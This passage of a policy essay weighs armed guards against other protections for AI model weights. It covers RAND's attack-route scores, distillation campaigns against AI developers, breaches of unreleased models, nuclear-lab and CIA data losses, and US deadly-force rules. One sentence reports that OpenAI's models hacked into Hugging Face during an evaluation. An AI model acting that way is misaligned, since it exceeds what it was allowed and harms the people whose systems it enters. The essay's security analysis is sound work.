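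The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access and recruiting or pressuring staff. They also agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. They were therefore most divided on cases like an OC5 armed break-in, so a 3 or a 5 instead of the 4 would not be surprising.

Armed guards probably aren't the main reason armed attack scores low. The scores do allow for deterrence, since RAND asked whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, as well as whether the attack would work. But RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only widely available security measures, which presumably means a receptionist and perhaps an unarmed guard. Fear of the police, or of retaliation against the state responsible, probably explains more of the low score, as does the availability of easier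 routes.

The table scores a company with weak computer security, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to dismiss armed guards. A developer that took RAND's advice would have much stronger computer security, and RAND doesn't score that case. If better security brought every other route down to a 2 for OC5 attackers while armed break-in stayed at 4, violence would be the attacker's best chance. A developer may therefore need to worry more about armed break-ins as its network security improves.

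RAND also scored individual steps rather than complete thefts, so an attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain. A theft might begin with someone planting a device in an office and end weeks later with a copy leaving over the network. A guard who stops the person with the device could prevent the whole theft, so "seven of 38" may understate what guards can do. The figure is weak evidence about whether guards need to shoot, since the person with the device is probably trying not to be noticed.

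The count of routes depends partly on how finely RAND divided them. RAND's list has four entries for attacks that run unauthorised code and one for armed break-ins. Someone could just as well split armed break-ins by time of day, or merge the four software entries, which would change the "two of 38" figure but not the danger.

How often attackers try each route matters more, and the table doesn't show it. RAND does warn that many attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

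1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Social engineering scores 3 even for amateurs, meaning a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. At 50 percent, three independent attempts have an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on the same company aren't fully independent, since staff who have caught one deception may be warier of the next. But a failed deception does the attacker little harm, and another attacker can try the next day. A failed armed raid leaves the attackers dead or in prison, and the company will probably double the guard. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of theft much more by remote routes than by violent ones.

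RAND mostly considered a foreign state trying to stay hidden. It also warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. Armed guards would help little there, since a private company's guards could hardly open fire on officers of their own government.

### Copying abilities through the public interface

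A rival can use distillation to get some of a model's value without obtaining its weights. This means training another model on the first model's answers. Developers do this legitimately, for instance to make a small model that imitates their own large one, but a competitor can do it without permission by sending a huge number of questions to a model that is open to customers.

In 2024 RAND scored distillation at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, among the lowest scores for any remote route. It also marked it as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly.

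Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that in February 2026 three leading American developers disclosed large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic reported that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that when the company released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

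That September, three American government agencies named the same three laboratories, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said the six had made distillation the core of their model development, which led to much shorter development times and lower costs.

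The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with the release dates. R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August, so GPT-5 could at most have contributed to later versions of V3. The general accusation doesn't depend on this detail, since the developers had described similar campaigns themselves.

Distillation is cheap compared with training a leading model from scratch. RAND cited a cost of half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model, so producing a billion tokens would cost about $5,000. Even at a hundred times that price, the tokens would cost $500,000, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The imitator still has to pay for its own computing power and engineers, so the saving is smaller than these figures suggest.

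Whether the campaigns prove RAND's low scores wrong depends on what counts as success. RAND was asking whether an attack would help someone steal the weights, and a model trained on Claude's answers has different weights and may lack many of Claude's abilities. But if the aim is to acquire part of what a rival paid to develop, distillation seems to have worked much better than you would expect from a score of 2 or 3.

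Armed guards are irrelevant to distillation, because the person asking the questions never comes near the building and the owner's machines send the answers out on purpose. A developer could lose some of the commercial value of its weights even if they were never stolen. The distilled model may not pose the same danger to life, because it won't necessarily have the abilities that made the original dangerous.

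Google has also reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies. At the time, it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by "advanced persistent threats", the skilled and patient hacking groups that often work for states. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks took place, because these groups are the most likely to go undetected. RAND noted that most of them stay inside a victim's systems for years before being discovered.

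### Attackers with AI agents

RAND categorizes attackers by their people, time and money, and AI is changing what attackers can do with each. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers misused its models. It concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more of a target's systems, with fewer resources. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body, says that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at many stages of an attack, including data theft.

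If AI agents let one capable professional do the work of ten, an attacker with an OC2 budget could have OC3 abilities. On RAND's scores, the chance of finding and using a zero-day would rise from 2 to 4. The score for armed break-in would stay at 1, because software helps much less with climbing a fence and fighting. Defenders have AI agents too, so not every remote score would necessarily rise to its OC3 level. But AI would still help attackers mostly on routes that don't pass a guard.

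The intruder need not be a person. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Deadly-force rules depend on threatening a thief who can hear an order to halt and is afraid to die.

### Stealing the know-how

An AI developer's research methods and design know-how are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's list to cover them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals the latest methods can therefore train a comparable model with much less computing power, but still needs computers, data and engineers to do it, whereas stolen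 weights are ready to run.

The new list has 44 routes in the same nine categories. Nine of the routes are physical, and armed break-in and military takeover are still the only violent ones. One addition is "shoulder surfing", reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A guard who searches bags for drives can't detect information that a visitor has memorized this way.

Twenty experts who contributed to a May 2025 workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. This category covers bribery, extortion, and employees who reveal information in conversation or at conferences. The experts also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The workshop was about know-how, which is harder to contain than weights, so its results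 don't carry over directly. But most of the routes on the new list come from the earlier list for weights, and the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 also agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Two known thefts fit this pattern. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how an engineer named Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. He did this between May 2022 and April 2023, at an average of about six pages a day. A guard at the entrance would have seen an employee arriving at work and leaving as usual.

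ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that a hacker took details of the designs of OpenAI, the other victim, from an internal discussion forum in early 2023. OpenAI believed the hacker was an individual without government ties, and it told its staff about the breach that April but did not tell the public. If that was right, a lone outsider obtained design secrets from a leading AI company without entering its offices.

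### What thieves have taken since

The incidents of 2026 show that intruders can often get close to a model without getting its weights. In April a group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026). The group reportedly got in through the account of someone at an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had been using Mythos regularly, though not for hacking (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

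The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about a later Anthropic risk report, describes a path that gave outsiders access to several models, including Mythos Preview. The path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them Mythos ran without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

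Closing the path ended the outsiders' access, which it would not have done if they had copied the weights. But someone could still get dangerous help during several weeks of unfiltered access, so protecting the weights file alone doesn't prevent every harm the weights make possible.

Thieves stole source code and internal repositories from the French developer Mistral in a breach in May 2026. *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the thieves threatened to leak the code and that Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. Source code can help a rival build a model, but it doesn't contain the trained weights.

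The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026 is the Fireworks breach, which exposed only incomplete weights. Neither that breach nor the other incidents required a thief to carry a stolen object past a guard. There is still no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing the complete weights of a closely guarded leading model.

An armed raid on a data centre would be very hard to keep out of the news, so the lack of reports is good evidence that thieves have not been using that route. The lack of a confirmed remote theft is much weaker evidence, because the owner may not know about a theft, or may know and say nothing, as OpenAI did for more than a year. A quiet physical entry could go unreported for the same reasons, as could a theft by an employee who copied the file and resigned a month later.

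## What happened when armed sites lost digital secrets?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights from an armed site, so the closest available evidence is how well armed sites have protected other valuable files. The best comparison is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's rule allowed its guards to use deadly force to stop someone stealing the plutonium there. The laboratory still lost control of nuclear weapons data at least three times between 1993 and 2006.

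### The Los Alamos tapes

Wen Ho Lee was a scientist in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he copied weapons design files onto portable computer tapes, and in 1997 he made one more tape. The files totaled more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). A trillion-parameter AI model that takes up 2 terabytes is about 2,500 times the size of those files.

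In *Statement for the Record*, Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) told two Senate committees that Lee relabelled classified files as unclassified and moved them from the secure part of the laboratory's computer system to the open part. He then copied them to tape on a colleague's computer in another division, because scientists in X Division did not have their own tape drives in 1993. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

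A guard at the door of X Division would have seen Lee walk out with nothing, because he had already sent the files out over the network. By 1997 the laboratory had started letting scientists attach tape drives to secure computers, so he copied the last set of files directly to tape.

The computer system recorded each transfer under Lee's user number, but nobody checked the records for years. The FBI investigated him in 1994 and again from 1996 over other suspicions, and the senators faulted it for never examining his computer. Agents found a list of the files when they searched his office in March 1999, about six years after the first transfers.

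The laboratory had already barred Lee from X Division on December 23, 1998, after he admitted to unreported contacts with foreign scientists. He tried to get in five times that evening and failed, then tried again at 3:30 the next morning and 12 more times by February 10. In January he also asked the computer help desk to restore his account. Nobody had told the staff there why he had lost it, so they switched it back on. He used it to delete files from the server, even though the laboratory no longer trusted him to enter the building unescorted.

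Investigators never found seven of the tapes. Lee spent 278 days in jail before pleading guilty in September 2000 to one of the 59 counts against him. Just before the hearing, he revealed he had copied the tapes, so 14 or more might be missing. He told investigators he had thrown the tapes into the laboratory's trash. The FBI dug more than ten tapes out of a landfill, but none were his, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *The mystery deepens; the tapes aren't found*.

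Reno and Freeh said the government accepted the plea above all to find out from Lee what had happened to the tapes. This is an argument against shooting someone who steals data, because the thief may be the only person who knows how many copies exist and where they are. Guards who kill a plutonium thief at the fence don't face this problem, because they still get the canister back.

Officials also disagreed about how dangerous the loss was. The laboratory's head of nuclear weapons testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" if they reached someone who knew how to use them. Reno and Freeh maintained that the data was secret, but the Congressional Research Service's *China* describes it as not classified at the time. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and the judge apologised to him for the conditions of his detention. A guard deciding whether to shoot would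 have had seconds to settle a question on which senior officials still disagreed after a long investigation.

### Two drives behind a photocopier

On May 7, 2000, with a wildfire approaching, members of a Los Alamos emergency team went to a vault in X Division to secure two hard drives and found them missing. The team's job was to disarm nuclear devices, and the drives held information that could have helped a hostile country design one. Each drive was about the size of a pack of cards, which is also about the size of two kilograms of plutonium.

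The laboratory's director did not hear of the loss until June 1. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that the drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier inside X Division, in a room that investigators had searched repeatedly. Two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton (2000), reviewed the incident for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* and could not establish whether someone had lost, misplaced or stolen the drives, which might have been gone since January.

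Armed guards are better suited to this case than to any of the others, because the data was on drives kept in a vault, much as a canister of plutonium would be. The drives may never have left the building. Someone may have taken them out of the vault and then not dared to carry them past the guards, or may simply have mislaid them.

Recovering the drives did not show whether anyone had copied them. In Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000), the director concedes that any of the 26 team members with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them unnoticed. The FBI closed its inquiry without identifying who was responsible. IT World Canada reported that the FBI found no evidence that anyone had compromised the data, but a careful person can copy a drive without changing anything on it. Weighing recovered plutonium, by contrast,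 would show whether any was missing.

The investigation may have made the drives harder to find. One official told the *Los Angeles Times* that whoever had them was probably afraid to come forward and had dropped them behind the copier. Baker and Hamilton found that staff feared prosecution for security mistakes, and they recommended ending the laboratory's "zero tolerance" policy so that people would report losses. More threatening security rules can deter theft, but they can also make employees slower to report a loss, which gives a thief time to copy the data.

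Baker and Hamilton also pointed out that the scientists left work every day with nuclear secrets in their heads, which no number of guards could prevent. In this respect weights are easier to protect than weapons designs, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers.

### Open ports in a locked room

In September 2005, Los Alamos began scanning classified documents into an electronic archive. A subcontractor's employee did most of the work on one part of the project in a secured "vault-type room". On October 17, 2006, about two months after that part ended, local police answered a call at the former employee's home and found classified documents on a flash drive and several hundred printed pages. The watchdog group POGO reported 408 classified documents on three memory sticks, plus 456 pages on paper, and said that police had found them by chance in a drug raid.

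The employee had permission to be in the room, so a guard checking badges would have let them in. The Energy Department's inspector general, Friedman, reported in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that nobody had disabled or secured any of the ports on the room's rack-mounted classified computers, so anyone who could reach them could plug in a flash drive. After the Lee case, the energy secretary had already ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices.

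The laboratory had bought locking racks for such computers after an earlier incident in 2002. Officials later decided that racks inside vaults could stay unlocked, so the vault became a reason to leave the computers in it poorly protected. Friedman concluded that locking the racks would most likely have prevented the theft of the electronic files.

The employee also had access to a high-speed classified printer that the job did not require. Co-workers said the room was so noisy that they could not hear the printer running. Guards searching bags at the exit would have had a better chance of finding the paper than the flash drives. Printed double-sided, 456 pages make a stack about an inch thick, though someone could carry them out a few at a time.

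Los Alamos had too few people watching its computers. The security officer for this network told Friedman that it covered 22 square miles and had about 150 active users. The officer seldom visited the room and did not know about the scanning project. The federal office overseeing the laboratory had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to review the laboratory's computer systems, who had no time to visit them.

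### The CIA's hacking tools

The CIA also has armed officers at its buildings. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material about the agency's hacking tools under the name "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called it the largest data loss in the agency's history.

Investigators concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016, but they could only say that the amount was between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, an almost 190-fold difference. The lower figure is less than half the size of a trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight, while the higher figure equals 17 copies of that model at 2 terabytes each.

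The range is so wide because nobody monitored users' activity on the network. Users also shared administrators' passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable media such as portable drives. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year later. If the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the investigators wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

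The "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools and took up several terabytes, seems not to have been stolen. Investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, because it was better protected, its size made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks had released older versions of the tools rather than the final ones. This is some support for RAND's view that the size of a weights file helps the defender, though the folder's stronger protection makes it hard to tell how much size mattered.

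Prosecutors charged a former CIA employee, Joshua Schulte. His first trial ended in a mistrial on the main charges in March 2020, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020). A second jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024, almost seven years after the documents appeared on the internet.

### From a stolen tool to WannaCry

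Hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did more visible damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in August 2016. The following April it released EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers and lock their files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

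Nobody has publicly established how the tools left the NSA, so the case is not evidence about its guards. Harold Martin, a contractor, had been taking classified material home for about 20 years when the FBI arrested him in August 2016, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

WannaCry is better evidence about recovery. The NSA could not get EternalBlue back from everyone who had downloaded it, but Microsoft could patch the flaw it exploited and had done so in March, two months before the attack. Computers with the patch were safe from EternalBlue. WannaCry spread so widely because many people had not installed the patch.

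Stolen weights would be harder to counter with software repairs. EternalBlue depended on a particular flaw, and repairing that flaw made the tool useless. If a stolen model could find flaws in software, whoever held the weights could set it to look for another each time defenders repaired one it had exploited.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, the engineer who uploaded Google's confidential files to his personal cloud account, worked in ordinary offices, and his case offers a rough comparison with the armed sites. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from that account to his own computer, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, nearly two years after the first upload. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres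 use to train large AI models, but they were not a model's weights.

Ding's method was much like Lee's. Each man had permission to use the files, moved them to a place with weaker protection, and later copied them onto something he controlled. The guards at Los Alamos were authorized to use deadly force, but they do not seem to have forced Lee into a plan very different from the one that worked for Ding at an office without such guards. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

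In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that prosecutors had not shown that the people Ding worked with in China had ties to that government.

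Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company in China, an investment firm, and three entities connected with that firm. The sanctions may make it harder for them to profit from the theft, but they don't help determine how many copies of Google's files exist.

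### Thefts that left no record

The four losses from armed sites whose circumstances officials have described came to light in odd ways.

| What went missing | Time before anyone noticed | How the loss came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos design files on tapes | About six years from the first transfer | FBI agents searched Lee's office over a different suspected leak |
| Los Alamos hard drives | Unknown, possibly four months | Staff went to secure them from a wildfire |
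| Los Alamos scanned documents | Up to 13 months | Police searched a home in a drug investigation |
| CIA hacking tools | About a year | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |

No guard or computer alarm uncovered any of these losses. It took a wildfire or a drug raid to reveal them, so others have probably gone undiscovered.

The known cases also leave out the thefts that guards prevented, so they can't show how many there were. Suppose that over a decade, a laboratory's guards deterred 20 groups of outsiders who would otherwise have broken in, while three insiders copied files anyway. The public record would show three insider thefts and no break-ins. It would look the same if no outsider had ever considered breaking in and the guards had made no difference.

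Armed guards may well have stopped outsiders who would otherwise have walked in and taken a tape or a drive. A defender of guards could even argue that the pattern shows they are working, since the remaining thefts would be by people they let in. But guards don't help against these insiders, and RAND's experts rated recruiting an insider as a far more promising way to steal weights than an armed break-in.

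These cases also all come from a search for armed sites that had lost data, so we should expect the guards to have failed in each one. Los Alamos had more than 10,000 employees and over 2,700 separate classified operations in 2006, and most of its staff presumably never took anything. We can't calculate a rate of theft from three known losses in 13 years, or tell from them whether a site without armed guards would have done worse.

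A better comparison is between digital secrets and plutonium at the same laboratory. The same protective force guarded both at Los Alamos, and there is no publicly confirmed theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium from the site. Guards explain only part of the difference, because fewer people could reach the plutonium, staff measured and counted it, and monitors could detect it at the exits. The comparison still suggests that armed protection works better when a site can tell that something is missing and a thief has to physically carry it out.

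These cases are weaker evidence against armed guards because both sites also had poor computer security. At the CIA people shared passwords, and at Los Alamos they left ports open, so neither case tested armed guards combined with good computer controls. A developer with both might do much better than either site. But in the 2006 case Friedman pointed to a cheap rack lock that would most likely have stopped the copying, and it is hard to think of a change to the guards' authority to shoot that would have been as likely to help. Searching everyone on the way out might have caught the paper or the drives, but the guards would not have needed guns to do that.

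### What the sites changed

The reforms that followed mostly concerned how data was handled. After the 2000 incident, the energy secretary ordered tighter control over who entered and left vaults, written logs, and encryption of some storage devices. Encryption protects data even when a drive gets past the guards, because no one can read the drive or a copy of it without the key. Baker and Hamilton also suggested bar codes, self-destroying disks, and rules requiring two people to be present. They proposed that emergency teams in the field receive data over secure communications instead of carrying drives, which would leave the guards fewer drives to watch.

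In 2006 Los Alamos managers told Friedman that they had secured almost all the vulnerable USB ports, had ordered staff to hand in flash drives, and had ordered that all racks holding classified computers be locked. The CIA's investigators recommended separating hacking tools from one another and limiting each to the people who needed it. They also blamed the lack of user monitoring, because they thought monitoring could have deterred or detected the theft. The recommendations that the CIA has released don't include more armed officers, but the agency removed large parts of the document before releasing it.

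This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the energy secretary had asked Friedman about access to classified information, and an inspector with that task will naturally recommend better computer controls. Baker and Hamilton had a broader assignment and considered physical protection too. They wanted the laboratory to think of security as including staff morale as well as "guns, guards, gates."

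Better rules for handling data did not always prevent losses either. After the 2000 loss, Los Alamos required bar codes on stored hard drives and sign-out sheets for anyone taking one. Another drive later went missing anyway, according to POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*. When police found the flash drive, seven years after the 1999 order to block the copying of classified files, the Energy Department still had not written that order into its cyber security policy.

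## Do existing deadly-force rules already cover information that can be copied?

Energy Department rules let guards use deadly force to protect certain property, including nuclear weapons and nuclear material, but not data. A guard at Los Alamos who caught Wen Ho Lee walking out with his tapes could have arrested him, but could not have shot him merely to keep the tapes on the site. An Army guard protecting similar files might have had more freedom to shoot. For 35 years, federal regulations included an Army rule that allowed deadly force against espionage aimed at information. The Defense Department's current directive still gives places that hold "sensitive codes" as an example of what guards may use deadly force to protect.

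These texts provide the best objection to the view that deadly-force rules fit model weights poorly. A spy can copy a code or a secret plan just as a hacker can copy a model, yet the rules cover such secrets.

### The Army's rule on espionage

The Department of the Army's *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (2017) is a late printing of a rule the Army first published in April 1983. As under the other rules, guards could use deadly force only in extreme need, but this rule allowed it for more reasons. They could shoot to prevent "theft, damage, or espionage aimed at property or information" that a commander or other competent authority had specified as vital to national security. A threat of espionage against such information was enough, but for information that was only "substantially important", guards had to wait for actual espionage.

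They could also shoot to stop someone from escaping if that person's unauthorised presence near vital information made it reasonable to fear espionage. They might therefore have shot a fleeing stranger before anyone knew whether anything was missing.

None of these clauses required a danger to life. A commander could specify information as vital if its "loss, damage, or compromise" would seriously harm national security or an essential defence mission. The rule dealt separately with weapons and ammunition, which thieves could use to kill people. "Compromise" is the security term for a secret reaching someone who should not have it, which can happen even if the owner keeps the original. Someone who photographed a war plan and put it back in the safe would have committed espionage aimed at information, so the rule clearly covered copying. If the rule were still in force, a commander could probably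 apply it to an AI model's weights by declaring them vital.

The Army removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations on May 29, 2018. Its removal notice, the Department of the Army's *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (2018), described the text as internal policy that did not need to be in the Code, and referred readers to Army Regulation 190-14. That regulation had dropped espionage and information 25 years earlier. Its 1993 edition, the Department of the Army's *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement* (1993), lets commanders arm guards to protect classified information, but allows deadly force only against the "actual theft or sabotage" of vital assets. This edition appears to be the latest, and Army guards must in any case follow the Defense Department's directive.

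The Army therefore had two conflicting texts for a quarter of a century. Its *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement* (December 2015) proposed to bring the Code into line, but the 2017 edition still had the 1983 wording.

The Army does not seem to have explained why it dropped information from the rule. The summary of changes in the 1993 regulation doesn't mention the deletion, and the summary in the 2015 proposal is mostly about training, stun devices and pepper spray. Officials may have decided that guards should not kill to protect a secret, or they may simply have copied the department-wide text the Army had to implement. The deletion is therefore good evidence of what the rule is now, but weak evidence that anyone considered and rejected the argument for protecting information.

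### How the Defense Department narrowed its definition

The Department of Defense's *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (1992) covered the whole department. Its examples of vital assets included "designated restricted areas containing strategic operational assets, sensitive codes, or special access programs". A special access program is a classified project with tighter limits on who may know about it than ordinary secrecy rules impose. The military has developed stealth aircraft in such programs.

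In 1992 an asset could qualify as vital if its loss, damage or compromise would seriously jeopardise a national defence mission, even if the asset was not dangerous. A separate clause, headed "Assets Not Involving National Security But Inherently Dangerous To Others", covered missiles, explosives and similar property. A code could therefore qualify just because a mission depended on keeping it secret.

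By 2011 the definition was much narrower. The Department of Defense's *Carrying of Firearms and the Use of Force by DoD Personnel* (2011) required the President to designate the asset and find that its theft or sabotage would both jeopardise a defence mission and put lives in imminent danger. The definition no longer included the word "compromise", but it was broader in one respect, because the President could now designate property that did not belong to the department. The department had issued another directive in 2001 and a memorandum in 2006, so it may have made these changes in 2001, 2006 or 2011.

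The current directive, from 2016, keeps the 2011 definition almost word for word, including the codes and the special access programs. But the department has tightened the rules on escapes twice. In 1992 guards could shoot to stop someone from escaping if they had probable cause to believe the person had stolen a vital asset. In 2011 the department added that the person must pose an imminent threat to people nearby. Since 2016 the original offence must also have involved inflicting or threatening serious injury or death. In 1992 guards could have shot a spy who was running away with a code book if nothing less could stop the escape. Today a guard would probably have to argue that the theft was still in progress to justify shooting.

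### What the Energy Department left out

The Energy Department published its rule in July 1985, two years after the Army's. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's officers carry guns to protect nuclear weapons, special nuclear material, classified matter, nuclear facilities and related property. But classified matter is not among the property they may protect with deadly force. In September 2025, CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, still showed the same clauses on nuclear weapons and material.

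The drafters probably left classified matter out of the grounds for deadly force on purpose, because the same regulation covers stolen secrets in its rules on arrest. Officers may arrest someone without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed the felony of passing on, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. When making an arrest, they may use only the physical force that is reasonable and necessary.

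The design of a hydrogen bomb isn't on the list, although few secrets could contribute to more deaths. This is strong evidence that American law doesn't generally treat dangerous information like dangerous material.

A defender of armed protection could reply that some future model might be more dangerous to lose than a bomb design. Someone who steals a bomb design also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which guards already protect with deadly force, while someone who steals weights needs only computers, which are much easier to get. That is a fair point about how much harm a theft could do, but it doesn't make guards any more able to prevent one.

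| Rule | Property or information covered | Who decides what qualifies | Must the loss endanger life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, 1983 | Property and information vital or substantially important to national security | A commander or other competent authority | No |
| Energy Department, 1985 | Nuclear weapons and larger amounts of special nuclear material | The rule names them | The department considers that it always does |
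| Defense Department, 1992 | Vital assets, such as restricted areas containing codes | No particular official named | No |
| Defense Department, 2011 and 2016 | Vital assets, with nearly the same examples | The President | Yes |

The table leaves out the Defense Department's separate clause on inherently dangerous property and the similar clause in the Army's rule.

### Does the directive protect secrets or places?

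Much of the objection now depends on a few words in the current directive's glossary. On a broad reading, the directive protects the codes and programs, and mentions restricted areas only because that is where people keep them. Nobody can steal a restricted area, so "theft" must refer to what is inside, and much of what is inside a special access program is information. On this reading, a president could designate a room of servers holding weights under the existing wording.

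On a narrower reading, the directive protects places. A restricted area has a boundary, and a guard can see someone break through it. In its glossary, the Department of Defense defines "DoD property" as real property, meaning land and buildings, and a vital asset as "non-DoD or DoD property" that the President has designated. If "property" means the same thing in both entries, only places can be vital assets. But the list of examples also includes nuclear weapons, which are neither land nor buildings. The drafters probably didn't use the word consistently, which weakens any argument that depends on its exact meaning.

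The broad reading seems slightly better to the extent that it explains why the clause mentions "theft". But it gives only limited support for shooting someone who is stealing model weights. When the Army wrote its rule in 1983, secrets were usually on paper, film or tape. A spy who photographed a code book had made a copy, but the film was in the spy's pocket, and a guard who stopped the spy at the gate would get it back. The rule could therefore cover copying and still assume that the thief had to pass the guards, which isn't true when someone can send the copy over a network.

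Codes also differ from weights in that an owner who discovers a theft in time can replace them, as with a stolen password.

Someone defending deadly force to protect weights could argue that this difference helps their case rather than making the law on codes irrelevant. If the law allows deadly force to protect something replaceable, it should surely allow it for something that no one can replace or cancel. Special access programs make this argument stronger. Once a rival has seen the plans for an aircraft, an air force can't change the shape of the ones it has already built, so those plans, like weights, stay valuable after a theft.

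But this argument, too, is only about how bad the loss would be. The comparison with aircraft plans is good if the only copies of the weights are in a locked room with no outside connection, but poor if the weights are on servers that handle requests from customers all over the world.

The current wording also creates difficulties that the 1983 rule did not. A suspicious person near the servers would not be enough to justify deadly force, and it is unsettled how dangerous a model would have to be to pose the required imminent threat to life.

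A commander on the scene might try to classify a drive containing a stolen model's weights as inherently dangerous property, which would not require the President's involvement. The commander might do this if they believed the model would soon help someone release a pathogen. But it would stretch the category considerably, since all the department's examples are physical objects or substances that can injure people directly.

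Either route would give authority only to the department's staff and armed contractors. If the President designated a private company's weights, the company's guards would not gain any power to shoot under the directive.

### Is copying theft?

The Energy Department's rule and the Defense Department's directive both refer to "theft" without defining it. Courts have often had to decide whether someone who copies something has stolen it.

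In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), prosecutors charged Paul Dowling with moving stolen goods between states because he shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records. The Supreme Court held that the records infringed copyright but were not stolen goods. Justice Blackmun wrote that an infringer does not take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive its owner of its use. That description would also fit someone who copies weights from a server. But Dowling's records were not secret, and copying a secret can destroy most of its value even if the owner still has it.

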